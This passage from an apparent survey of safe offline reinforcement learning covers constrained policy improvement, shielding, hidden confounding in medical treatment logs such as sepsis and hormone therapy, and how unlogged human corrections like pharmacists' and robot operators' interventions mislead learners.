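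Without the constraint, the algorithm often chose settings that made low blood sugar worse, even though the return already penalized low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials. By the rule of three, that bounds its error rate at about 1.5%, under the permitted 5%. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five months. The constraint mattered most for short logs. With more than about 75 days of data, the unconstrained algorithm was also safe at least 95% of the time.

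This experiment avoids several of the problems with hidden harm. The guarantee is for one patient, so no average over people can hide harm to a subgroup. The log also records harm minute by minute. If a patient measured glucose only before meals, the log would have no overnight readings, and the algorithm could not limit lows that happen then.

The constraint is also relative to the logged policy, so if the doctor's initial settings caused dangerous lows every week, it allows new settings that do the same. An absolute limit would replace the logged policy's harm rate with a fixed number, as in the grade predictor.

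Margins are also hard to set when harms are rare. The algorithm in the insulin experiment uses a t-test, whose margin depends on how much the data vary. In a log with no catastrophes, every episode has a harm score of zero, so every candidate's estimated harm is zero with a margin of zero, and any candidate with some data behind it would pass. The insulin experiment avoided this problem because glucose readings vary from day to day. Hoeffding's inequality instead gives margins that are too wide. With 3,000 unweighted episodes, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, which can't confirm a harm rate near 0.1%.

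Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address undesirable behavior that the user never considered. Someone has to think of the harm, and the log has to contain enough information to score it.

### Multi-objective SPIBB: no loss on any recorded objective

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to baseline bootstrapping. The log contains several rewards per step, for example one for survival and one for side effects. The user weights the rewards, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest weighted total among those that fall below the baseline by no more than the slack ζ on any reward. One δ covers all the rewards together. If the user chooses the weights badly, the policy may improve the wrong thing, but it shouldn't make any recorded objective much worse.

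The algorithm starts from Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for departing from the baseline. For each reward, it also requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the estimated model. The baseline always meets these requirements, so the algorithm always has a policy to return. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards, so extra rewards need almost no extra data.

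The slack ζ needs to be chosen more carefully when harms are rare. Suppose 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe bound the baseline's catastrophe rate at 0.1%, and the slack allows the new policy's rate to exceed the baseline's by one percentage point. The bound on the new policy's rate is then 1.1%, nearly all of it from the slack. The definition uses the same ζ for every reward, so unless the user rescales the rewards, a value that is sensible for survival can be far too large for catastrophes.

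The theoretical guarantee is weak at practical settings. For each reward, the theorem allows a loss of εV_max/(1 − γ) in every state, where ε is the budget. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is ten times V_max, the largest possible value. The proof also relies on the first Soft-SPIBB theorem, including a use of Hoeffding's inequality that Scholl and colleagues later could not justify.

The experiments are more encouraging. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random ten-by-ten grids, each with a goal and scattered pits. One reward function rewarded reaching the goal quickly, and the other penalized each step in a pit. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward. They tested logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories, with δ = 0.1.

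Maximizing the weighted total often failed, no matter how much data it had. Adding the condition for each reward but not the budget still often failed on small logs, because the estimates of each action's effects were poor. Using both the condition and the budget kept the average failure rate below 10%, although a looser budget led to more failures. A multi-objective version of the high-confidence test also stayed below 10%, but it improved less on the baseline when both methods were well tuned.

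They then used the intensive-care records of 20,954 sepsis patients, grouped into 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was for survival, and the other penalized any treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in that state. In 722 of the states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. A policy trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of the 722, and more than half of those recommendations were for large doses. A multi-objective policy that weighted both rewards equally recommended vasopressors in 93 of the 722.

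The survival-only policy also had an estimated survival return of about 98 out of 100, compared with 65 for the clinicians. That implies that about 99% of patients would survive, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care. Such an implausible estimate is a good reason to keep a policy close to what clinicians do.

However, the experiment's second reward measures how unusual a treatment is, not whether it hurt anyone. If clinicians commonly do something harmful, a policy that follows common practice will repeat the harm. To test for harm directly, the hospital would have to record it at each step or at the end of each stay.

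Satija and colleagues also describe how to turn the comparison into an absolute limit. The user sets a minimum value for some reward, and the algorithm returns a policy only if the baseline's value, plus the estimated improvement, minus the possible error, reaches that minimum. Otherwise it returns no solution. For a limit on catastrophes, this requires good evidence about the baseline's own catastrophe rate, and by the rule of three, that evidence accumulates slowly.

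### Shielding: an absolute limit on reaching unsafe states

A shield removes risky actions before the algorithm chooses among the rest. Using one does not require assuming that the baseline was safe. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from the log in three steps.

1. For every recorded state-action pair, estimate the probability of each possible next state and put a margin around it. With high probability, the true environment lies within all these margins.
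2. For every action, calculate the worst-case probability of reaching a target state before an unsafe one. This calculation assumes the least favorable transition probabilities within the margins and the safest possible choices afterward.
3. Remove the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk that the user will accept.

In symbols, the second step solves

$$Q(s,a)=\min_{T}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

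where T ranges over the transition probabilities within the margins, V is 1 in target states and V is 0 in unsafe ones. Suppose an action led to the target in 95% of its records and to an unsafe state in 5%, with a margin of 0.1. Its worst-case probability of success is 0.85, so a shield with θ = 0.2 allows it. With a quarter of the records, the margin doubles, the worst case drops to 0.75, and the shield removes the action.

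The limit is absolute, but it applies to each action separately and ignores risks that the policy has already taken. A route might have ten stages, each with a safe path and a shortcut that carries a 10% risk of disaster. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows every shortcut because the policy could take the safe path at all later stages. A policy optimized for speed will take all ten shortcuts, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable, so their "θ-safe policy" is one that uses only permitted actions, and its overall risk can exceed θ.

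Some states may have no action that meets the threshold θ. The shield then allows the least risky action and any others that are nearly as good, so θ no longer limits the risk there. The thresholds in the experiments were also loose, at 0.2 on three of the four problems and 0.01 on the Pac-Man maze. A threshold of 0.001 would require far more data. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, at 90% confidence, the margin falls below 0.001 only after about five million records of a state-action pair. An action does not need this many records if, according to the user's map of possible transitions, it cannot lead to an unsafe state.

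The experiments had 1,000 runs on each problem. On Frozen Lake, an eight-by-eight grid of slippery ice with holes, the shielded policies almost never had a negative average return, even with small datasets. With little data, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but only the unshielded ones fell into holes. More data narrowed the margins, so the shield allowed more actions, and on some problems the shielded baseline got worse.

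Galesloot and colleagues judged safety in these experiments by average return. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in their test problems, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes reaches one. But a policy that sometimes reaches unsafe states can still have a positive average if it succeeds often enough. Counting visits to unsafe states would have been a better test of a shield.

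In a hospital, death is easy to label as an unsafe state, and discharge is the natural target. But the log has no state for muscle weakness that appears a month later, so the shield would count a patient who develops it as having reached the target.

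## Hidden confounders: when the log omits what the decision-maker knew

Logs leave out the reasons for actions as well as their harms. For example, a log may not record that a patient looked grey and clammy, which led the doctor to give more steroid. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that influenced both the logged action and its outcome. It biases the estimate of the action's effect, and a larger log makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. An unrecorded variable that affects only the outcome, such as a genetic resistance that no doctor can detect, adds noise that averages out over many patients.

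The error can make a treatment look worse than it is, as with the steroid, but it can also make a treatment look better. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, explain that a drug looks effective for everyone if doctors give it only to the patients who will benefit most.

### A treatment that looks better than it is

Suppose an unrecorded condition U is 1 for half of a ward's patients and 0 for the rest. Treating a patient earns a reward of 1 if U = 1, and not treating earns 0.8 if U = 0. The wrong choice earns 0. The clinician sees U and makes the right choice 90% of the time.

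The average reward in the log is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. This is the clinician's true value, because the log is a direct sample of the clinician's work. But suppose someone uses the same log to evaluate a policy of treating everyone. Of the treated patients, 90% had U = 1, so their average reward is 0.90. If everyone were treated, only half would have U = 1, and the average would be 0.50.

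| Policy | Value estimated from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Always treat | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Never treat | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Treat half the patients at random | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the difference in two formulas:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

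$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s)$$

The first formula is the average reward among patients who received action a. The second is the average reward if someone gave a to every patient in state s, which is what do(a) means. In the example, the first formula gives U = 1 a weight of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5.

The last row of the table is a *clone*, a policy trained to imitate the logged decisions from the recorded variables alone. The chart shows no difference between the patients, and the clinician treated half of them, so the clone treats half at random. Its action probabilities match the log perfectly, but it earns 0.45 instead of the clinician's 0.81. No policy that uses only the chart can earn more than 0.50 here. To maintain 0.81, a hospital has to keep the clinician or at least give the software the clinician's decision as an input.

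### Where the guarantees break

Importance weighting divides by the probability of the logged action, which is 0.5 for every patient when estimated from the chart. Each treated patient therefore gets a weight of 2 when the candidate is "always treat". The real probability of treatment was 0.9 for patients with U = 1 and 0.1 for the others, so the correct weights are 1.11 and 10. With those weights, the estimate would be 0.45 × 1.11 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 × 0 = 0.50, the true value. The method's derivation assumes that an action has the same expected reward in the log as it would have if the candidate chose it, and that assumption fails here.

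The confidence bound doesn't help, because it accounts only for chance variation. With 100 records, Hoeffding's lower bound for "always treat" is about 0.66, below the clinician's 0.81, so the test rejects the policy. With 1,000 records, the bound is 0.82 and the test accepts it. The test starts accepting the policy at about 740 records, so in this case it protects patients only when it has too little data.

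SPIBB fails at every log size. While the counts are below the threshold, it copies the logged frequencies, which produces the clone, with a value of 0.45. Once both actions have enough records, it switches to "always treat", with a value of 0.50. The safety proof fails at the step that places the estimated rewards and transitions within ε of the true ones. The inequality used there establishes only that the estimates are close to what an infinitely long log would give, which is 0.90 for treatment. The proof also requires the new policy to handle doubtful state-action pairs exactly as the baseline did, but the clinician handled them by looking at the patient, which the software cannot do.

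The high-confidence test has a better fallback, because a rejection leaves the clinician in charge and the ward keeps its 0.81.

### Bounding the influence of the hidden variable

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden information affected the choice of treatment, and then to accept only policies that beat the baseline in the worst case within that limit. Let ẽ be the probability of the logged treatment given the chart, and e its probability given the chart and the hidden information. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which they took from earlier work in statistics, requires

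$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

Γ is the *sensitivity parameter*. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and a value of 2 means that hidden information can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 given the chart alone, but either 9 to 1 or 1 to 9 given U as well, so the true Γ is 9.

Their algorithm has four steps.

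1. Estimate ẽ for every record from the log.
2. Work out the possible weights for each record, which run from 1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/ẽ − 1).
3. For any candidate policy, find the weights in these ranges that make it look worst compared with the baseline. Sorting the records is enough to do this, because the worst case always gives the highest weights to the records on one side of a cutoff and the lowest to those on the other.
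4. Return the policy with the best worst case, or the baseline if no policy beats it.

If Γ = 2 in the example, the weight of each treated patient lies between 1.5 and 3. The worst case for "always treat" puts 1.5 on the successes and 3 on the failures, giving a value of 0.9 × 1.5 / (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3), or about 0.82, which is still above the clinician's 0.81. If Γ = 9, the worst case is exactly 0.50. The worst case falls below the clinician's value once Γ exceeds about 2.1, so a user who thought hidden signs could at most double the odds would still adopt the harmful policy.

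The guarantee depends on the true weights being inside the assumed ranges. If they are, then with two treatments and probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \hat G_\Gamma-\frac{BK+3}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(20/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here π₀ is the baseline, Ĝ is the worst-case estimated gain of the returned policy, and B is the largest possible size of an outcome. K depends on how flexible the set of allowed policies is, and ν is the smallest true probability of either treatment for any patient. Ĝ is never negative if the baseline is one of the allowed policies. The last term shrinks slowly as n grows. With B = 1, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, getting it below 0.1 takes more than a million records, even if K is zero. The ranges in step 2 don't shrink with more data, because they reflect ignorance about U, not a lack of records.

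The baseline in this method is a rule that uses only recorded variables, such as "treat no one" or a written guideline. If a hospital entered its clinicians' logged frequencies as π₀, the method would compare new policies with the clone, not the clinicians. "Always treat" beats the clone by 0.50 to 0.45, so a method could correctly certify it, but the hospital would lose 0.31 by replacing its clinicians with that policy. A comparison with the clinicians themselves should use their average logged outcome.

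### The hormone therapy study

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, one of the best-known cases of confounding in medicine. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study alongside a randomized trial. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The investigators stopped the trial's hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously common in it, and prescriptions fell by 80% after the trial. A popular explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well.

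This pair of studies made it possible to learn policies from confounded data and check them on randomized data. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an invented bonus for treated women that stood for relief from menopause symptoms. The baseline treated no one. With a bonus of 0.93 points, the results were as follows:

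| Γ used in training | Change from treating no one (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 |
| 1.11 | +0.25 |
| 1.13 | +0.08 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 |
| 1.28 | +0.02 |

Policies that almost ignored confounding did harm, and those with a moderate Γ improved on the baseline. With Γ above 1.28, the change stayed between zero and +0.08. But caution also prevented gains when a bonus of 1.5 points made treatment good for most women. The least cautious policies then gained 0.37, while those with a Γ of about 1.25 or more gained nothing.

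These effects are small. Systolic pressure typically varies by 15 to 20 points between people, so the difference between two trial arms of about 6,800 women each has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. The results support the general pattern of harm, then benefit, then no change, but they don't show precisely which values of Γ are safe.

### Sharper worst cases

Kallus and Zhou's bound is more pessimistic than its assumption requires. In the example with Γ = 2, the treated patients' weights must average 2 because half the patients received treatment. The worst-case weights of 1.5 and 3 average only 1.65, so the method rescales them, which raises the weight of the failures to about 3.6, above the limit of 3. If the weights must satisfy both the limit and the average, the worst case for "always treat" is 0.85 instead of 0.82, and the break-even Γ rises from 2.1 to 2.8.

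In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the exact worst case, or *sharp* bound. This replaces the search over weights, which can be unstable because a few records may have very large weights. Their estimator also has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators in large samples, and they extend it to improvement over a baseline. The estimator outperformed the existing methods on synthetic and real data.

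*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives similar formulas and combines them with doubly robust estimation, so users can estimate the treatment probabilities with standard machine learning methods, including some that converge too slowly for Kallus and Zhou's theory. The paper applies this robust method to two American social programs. For a job training program, a method that ignored confounding recommended training for nearly everyone, while the robust method became more selective as the assumed confounding grew, favoring people with more education but lower past earnings. For Head Start, a preschool program, the method that ignored confounding recommended enrolling no children, while the robust one recommended enrolling children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. The assumption about confounding can therefore change who is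 recommended for help, though the robust method's recommendations aren't necessarily better.

With a sharper bound, a user can find more of the improvements that a given Γ allows, but the bound doesn't protect a user who has chosen a Γ that is too small. In the example, the harmful policy passes the sharp test at Γ = 2.5 but fails the older, looser one.

### Choosing a parameter that the data cannot reveal

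The main objection is that no log can show what Γ is. A second ward could have no hidden condition and a clinician who treats half the patients by tossing a coin. Treatment there works for a random 90% of patients, and withholding it earns 0.8 for a random 90%. This ward's log would be indistinguishable from the first ward's, however many charts it contained, but "always treat" is worth 0.90 in the second ward and 0.50 in the first.

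We can't avoid the choice by assuming nothing about the hidden variable, because without some limit on hidden confounding, we can't use a log to certify an improvement on the people who produced it. Suppose 0 is the lowest possible reward. In the worst case, every patient would have earned 0 under the treatment they did not receive, so "always treat" is worth only 0.45, the share of the logged reward that came from treated patients. Any policy that reads only the chart would, in its worst case, earn reward only where it agrees with the clinician, so its value could not exceed the logged average.

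One way to pick a limit is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Kallus and Zhou left out each recorded variable in the hormone study in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. Apart from a few strong predictors such as age, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. They concluded that a policy should be safe for confounding of about that size, and suggested training with Γ = 1.14. That leaves almost no margin, because with a bonus of 0.93, training with Γ = 1.13 did slight harm and training with 1.15 did some good.

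Benchmarking also assumes that the hidden variable matters no more than the recorded ones. That is doubtful on a ward, where a doctor may decide mostly by looking at the patient. In the example, each item on the chart might shift the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.2 while U shifts them by a factor of 9. Benchmarking would then suggest Γ = 1.2, a value at which "always treat" passes easily.

A more modest approach is to report the break-even value and let readers judge it. An analyst could tell a hospital board that the new policy beats the clinicians unless unrecorded signs changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 2.8 or more. Doctors on the ward can judge better than a statistician whether an effect that large is plausible, and in this case they would probably say it is.

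Other methods use new information, such as an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner could conclude that raising prices sells more tickets. Fuel costs also change prices but not how many people want to fly, so the price changes they cause show how price itself affects sales. On a ward, the doctor on duty might serve as an instrument if some doctors treat more readily than others but all are equally skilled.

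Jin and colleagues explain that an instrument with two values usually identifies the effect only for people whose treatment it changed, and nobody can tell in advance who those people are. But an instrument can help set the sensitivity parameter. The job training program assigned eligibility at random, and Jin and colleagues used this to calculate a lower bound on the effect of training. They then chose the smallest parameter for which the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than that one.

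*Proxies* are recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden one, as a nurse's note about a patient's color might reflect U. In benchmark problems that da Costa Cunha and colleagues designed to contain confounding, their proxy-based method increased reward by 65%. Researchers still have to argue that the proxies or the instrument meet the necessary conditions, because they can't fully confirm this from the log. Shao acknowledges that real datasets may not meet these conditions.

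### Confounding over many decisions

When decisions are made in sequence, hidden variables are a bigger problem because they affect both the immediate reward and the next state. The uncertainty also multiplies with each decision. If each of 20 decisions has a probability of one half given the chart, and Γ is 1.2, the highest and lowest possible weights for the whole trajectory differ by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

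Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate an upper bound without any sensitivity parameter. They use the logged results for the share of decisions in which the logged policy took a given action, and assume the best possible reward and next state for the rest. In the one-step example, this gives "treat" an upper bound of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. They use this optimistic bound to help a learner decide what to try next. A ward that can't experiment needs a pessimistic bound instead, and without a limit on the confounding, no policy based on the chart would pass.

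Their experiments also show that caution about rare actions does not protect against hidden confounders. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, the policy that produced the log could sense the angle of the thigh joint, but the new policy could not. Without that sensor, a standard learner reached less than half of its normal performance. Adding values learned from the log with *conservative Q-learning*, a popular method that lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, did not solve the problem. Juliani and colleagues point out that coverage and confounding are separate issues, since an action can be recorded thousands of times and still be confounded.

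The model draws a new hidden variable at every step, but a patient's unrecorded frailty lasts for the whole stay. The next state therefore depends on the past as well as the current state, which violates the Markov assumption. The mix of hidden conditions can also differ between hospitals, so the environment may change in addition to being confounded.

### Sepsis treatment learned from intensive care records

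In septic shock, fluids alone can't maintain a patient's blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and specialists still debate how to balance the two treatments. Intensive care units record a lot of data, so this decision has become a popular test case for reinforcement learning.

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London presented in 2018. The system learned from the intensive care records of about 100,000 patients, according to the college's announcement (Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*), with returns from −100 to +100 depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for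 sepsis* that the system's choices had a reliably higher value on average than clinicians' choices. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the system's.

Neither result rules out confounding. The clinicians' value came directly from the outcomes of their own patients, but the system's value required an estimate of what would have happened under other treatments. The worked example produces the same pattern as the result about matching doses. Patients whose treatment matched "always treat" averaged 0.90 and the others averaged 0.72, although that policy is far worse than the clinician. A doctor may depart from the usual dose because the patient has a problem that the chart doesn't show.

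Critics soon responded. Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, challenged the claim in the title and complained that such applications of machine learning had received relatively little oversight. Others pointed to the tiny effective sample sizes in this kind of evaluation. The developers' more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, still describes the system's recommendations as useful. Randomized trials give some reason to doubt that rebalancing the two treatments would produce large gains. The largest trial of restricting fluids in early septic shock was stopped for futility and showed no mortality benefit, although the pooled evidence is too imprecise to rule out an important effect.

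A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to examine when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Lesnick, in a summary for clinicians, reports that the study's model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The model also recommended starting at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

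This study, known as OVISS, used much more varied data than a single hospital could provide, and its investigators tested how sensitive the result was to confounding. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites its *E-value* of 1.46. This means that a hidden variable could explain the whole result if it were associated with both vasopressin treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. The standard formula gives the same value from the odds ratio of 0.81, after a correction for how common death is. For the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the E-value is only about 1.27, so a weaker hidden variable would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive.

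Murray and colleagues list several candidates for that variable, none of which the study captured: the first choice of antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures, successful control of the source of infection, and the use of other vasopressors. Effective antibiotics could plausibly change the risk of death by a factor of 1.46, but it is unclear whether they were also that much more common among patients who received vasopressin as the model advised. Adding columns to the data might fill some of these gaps, and might also supply the recent trends and earlier treatments missing from the model's 14 variables, but a doctor's impression at the bedside is harder to add.

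Murray and colleagues also compare the result with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. They consider the OVISS estimate higher than expected. Part of the gap arises because the OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio, and odds ratios exaggerate effects when deaths are common. The same correction turns it into a relative risk of about 0.90, which is inside the trials' interval. The trials also don't directly test the model's claim about when to start the drug and for whom. The randomized evidence is therefore compatible with the OVISS estimate, but it doesn't rule out that the estimated benefit is entirely due to confounding.

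Critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Still, a May 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cites OVISS among the evidence for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than the 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min in current guidelines.

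New studies still learn policies from treatment records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (August 2026) trained a steroid-dosing policy with conservative Q-learning and checked it on a second database. That check can reveal whether the policy fits one hospital's quirks, but it can't reveal a bias that both databases share, such as one that arises because doctors everywhere respond to how a patient looks.

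A randomized trial can settle part of the vasopressin question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial in which hospitals either add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or wait until it reaches 0.4. The doses at which the model and the doctors typically start vasopressin both fall between these thresholds. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 31, 2026. Because hospitals are assigned to strategies at random, a patient's unrecorded condition can't influence the assignment. Doctors may still depart from the strategy for individual patients, so the trial measures the effect of recommending a threshold. It does not test the OVISS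 model's patient-by-patient advice.

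## Human oversight that the log does not show

A log can also omit human interventions. A pharmacist who corrects orders, or a safety driver who grabs the wheel, can make a dangerous policy look harmless. The good outcomes result from the policy and the person together, but in the data used for learning, they appear to result from the policy alone.

### The pharmacist example

Suppose hospital software places 10,000 orders for a drug. In 200 cases the patient has failing kidneys, and the usual dose would cause serious harm. A pharmacist catches 190 of these orders and halves the dose, which makes it safe. The other ten patients get the usual dose and are seriously harmed.

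A log that holds only the orders and the outcomes shows ten harms from 200 dangerous orders, or 5%, and a harm rate of 0.1% across all orders. Without the pharmacist, every dangerous order would cause harm, so the same software placing the same orders would harm 200 patients.

A policy learned from this log can be even worse. Suppose the software also withheld the drug from 400 other patients with failing kidneys, and 32 of them (8%) came to harm from the untreated illness. A learner that compares 5% with 8% will order the drug for all 600. Baseline bootstrapping would allow this change at any count threshold up to 200.

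| Harms among the 600 patients | With the pharmacist | Without the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 42 | 232 |
| New policy | 30 | 600 |

The new policy is an improvement if the pharmacist stays and still catches 95% of the dangerous orders. But it places 600 such orders, three times as many as the old policy. If the pharmacist has time to correct only 300, the other 300 patients come to harm, and the new policy is far worse than the old one.

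### What a learner gets wrong depends on what the log holds

Hospitals might log the dose the software ordered or the dose the patient received. The correction might also come after the patient receives the dose, for example if no pharmacist checks the orders but a nurse notices early signs of an overdose in 190 patients and gives them an antidote.

| What the log holds for the 200 orders | What a learner infers | What is true |
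|---|---|---|
| The dose given, with no mark of a correction | The software halved the dose 190 times | The software never halved it |
| The dose ordered | The usual dose harms 5% of these patients | It harms all of them |
| The dose given, but not the antidote | The usual dose harms 5% of these patients | It harms everyone who gets no antidote |

A log of doses given is the least misleading about the drug. It shows that the usual dose harmed all ten patients who received it and the half dose harmed none of 190, so a learner can pick up the pharmacist's correction and apply it. But the policy that produced this log is the software plus the pharmacist, so it is a mistake to enter the software alone as the baseline.

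With a count threshold of 20, for instance, baseline bootstrapping treats the usual dose as uncertain for patients with failing kidneys, because only ten of them received it. It therefore copies the baseline's probability of giving that dose. This probability is 10 in 600 if it is estimated from the log, but 200 in 600 if it is taken from the software. In the second case, the new policy would give the usual dose to a third of these patients, even though it harms all patients with failing kidneys. The safety theorem doesn't apply here, because the software alone did not produce the log.

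Importance weighting can estimate from the doses given how the software would do alone. An analyst divides the software's probability of ordering the usual dose, 200 in 600, by the frequency with which patients received it, 10 in 600. Each of the ten harmed patients gets a weight of 20, which gives the correct 200 harms. This works only if the pharmacist missed those ten orders by chance. If the pharmacist let them through because of something the chart doesn't show, the estimate is confounded. The estimate also rests on only ten records. A better pharmacist would have left less evidence of danger in the log, and a perfect one would have left none, so the weighted harms from the usual dose would add up to zero.

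A log of doses ordered is worse, because it pairs the usual dose with the outcomes of the half dose. A log that omits the antidote misleads a learner in the same way, although every entry about the drug is accurate.

### Credit for a rescue

Late corrections are common in robot training, because people take control when a robot is about to break something. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as zipping a marker into a soft pouch. Each attempt produced a single label, success or failure. A learner that applies this label to every step reinforces the mistake that made a rescue necessary if the attempt succeeds, and penalizes the person's corrections if it fails.

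Their solution depends on a log of who was in control at each moment. If the robot worked alone, the label applies to the whole attempt. If a person stepped in, the label applies only to what the robot did after the last intervention, and the person's movements serve as examples to imitate. Success rates on three tasks rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38% with the best version of the full method. It is unclear how much the rule for applying the label contributed, because the relevant comparison also changed how the method weights its data.

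*TORL-VLA* (2026) addresses the problem in the value estimate itself. The value of an action normally includes the estimated value of whatever follows. When a person takes over right after the robot's action, this method drops the later value and subtracts a fixed cost:

$$\text{target}=\begin{cases} R+\gamma^{K}\,Q(\text{next}) & \text{if the robot keeps control}\\ R-c & \text{if a person takes over}\end{cases}$$

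R is the reward during the K steps of the action, and c is the penalty for an intervention. If a robot's grip on an egg starts to slip and a person finishes the job, the slipping grip gets a negative value instead of credit for a successful delivery. The ordinary estimate assumes that someone will always be there to help. The new estimate treats every takeover as a failure, so it undervalues the robot's action if the person stepped in unnecessarily.

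### Which values presuppose the override

The choice of learning objective also matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the usual Markov decision process to a *modified-action* version. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the policy is π. If the software's policy is to order the usual dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the pharmacist makes this probability 0.05 for the usual dose and 0.95 for the half dose.

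Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They differ in how they value that next state, s′:

$$\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\qquad \sum_{a'}P_A(a'\mid\pi,s')\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the first expression, which assumes that the learner will take the best action and that nobody will override it. The expression with π assumes that the policy's own choices take effect, and the one with P_A uses the actions taken after any override.

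Suppose a decision today leads tomorrow to a patient with failing kidneys, and the current software will order the usual dose. Harm counts as −1 and any other outcome as 0. The first expression gives 0, the correct value for a policy that has learned to halve the dose. The second gives −1, which is correct for the current software on its own, and the third gives −0.05, which is correct for the current software with the pharmacist.

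Langlois and Everitt prove that algorithms based on either of the first two expressions end up with the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions. The expression with P_A, which the standard form of the Sarsa algorithm uses, leads to a policy that accounts for overrides of later decisions but not of the current one. Methods that search for the policy with the highest observed total reward, such as evolution strategies, lead to a policy that accounts for every override. The proofs assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible with a fixed log.

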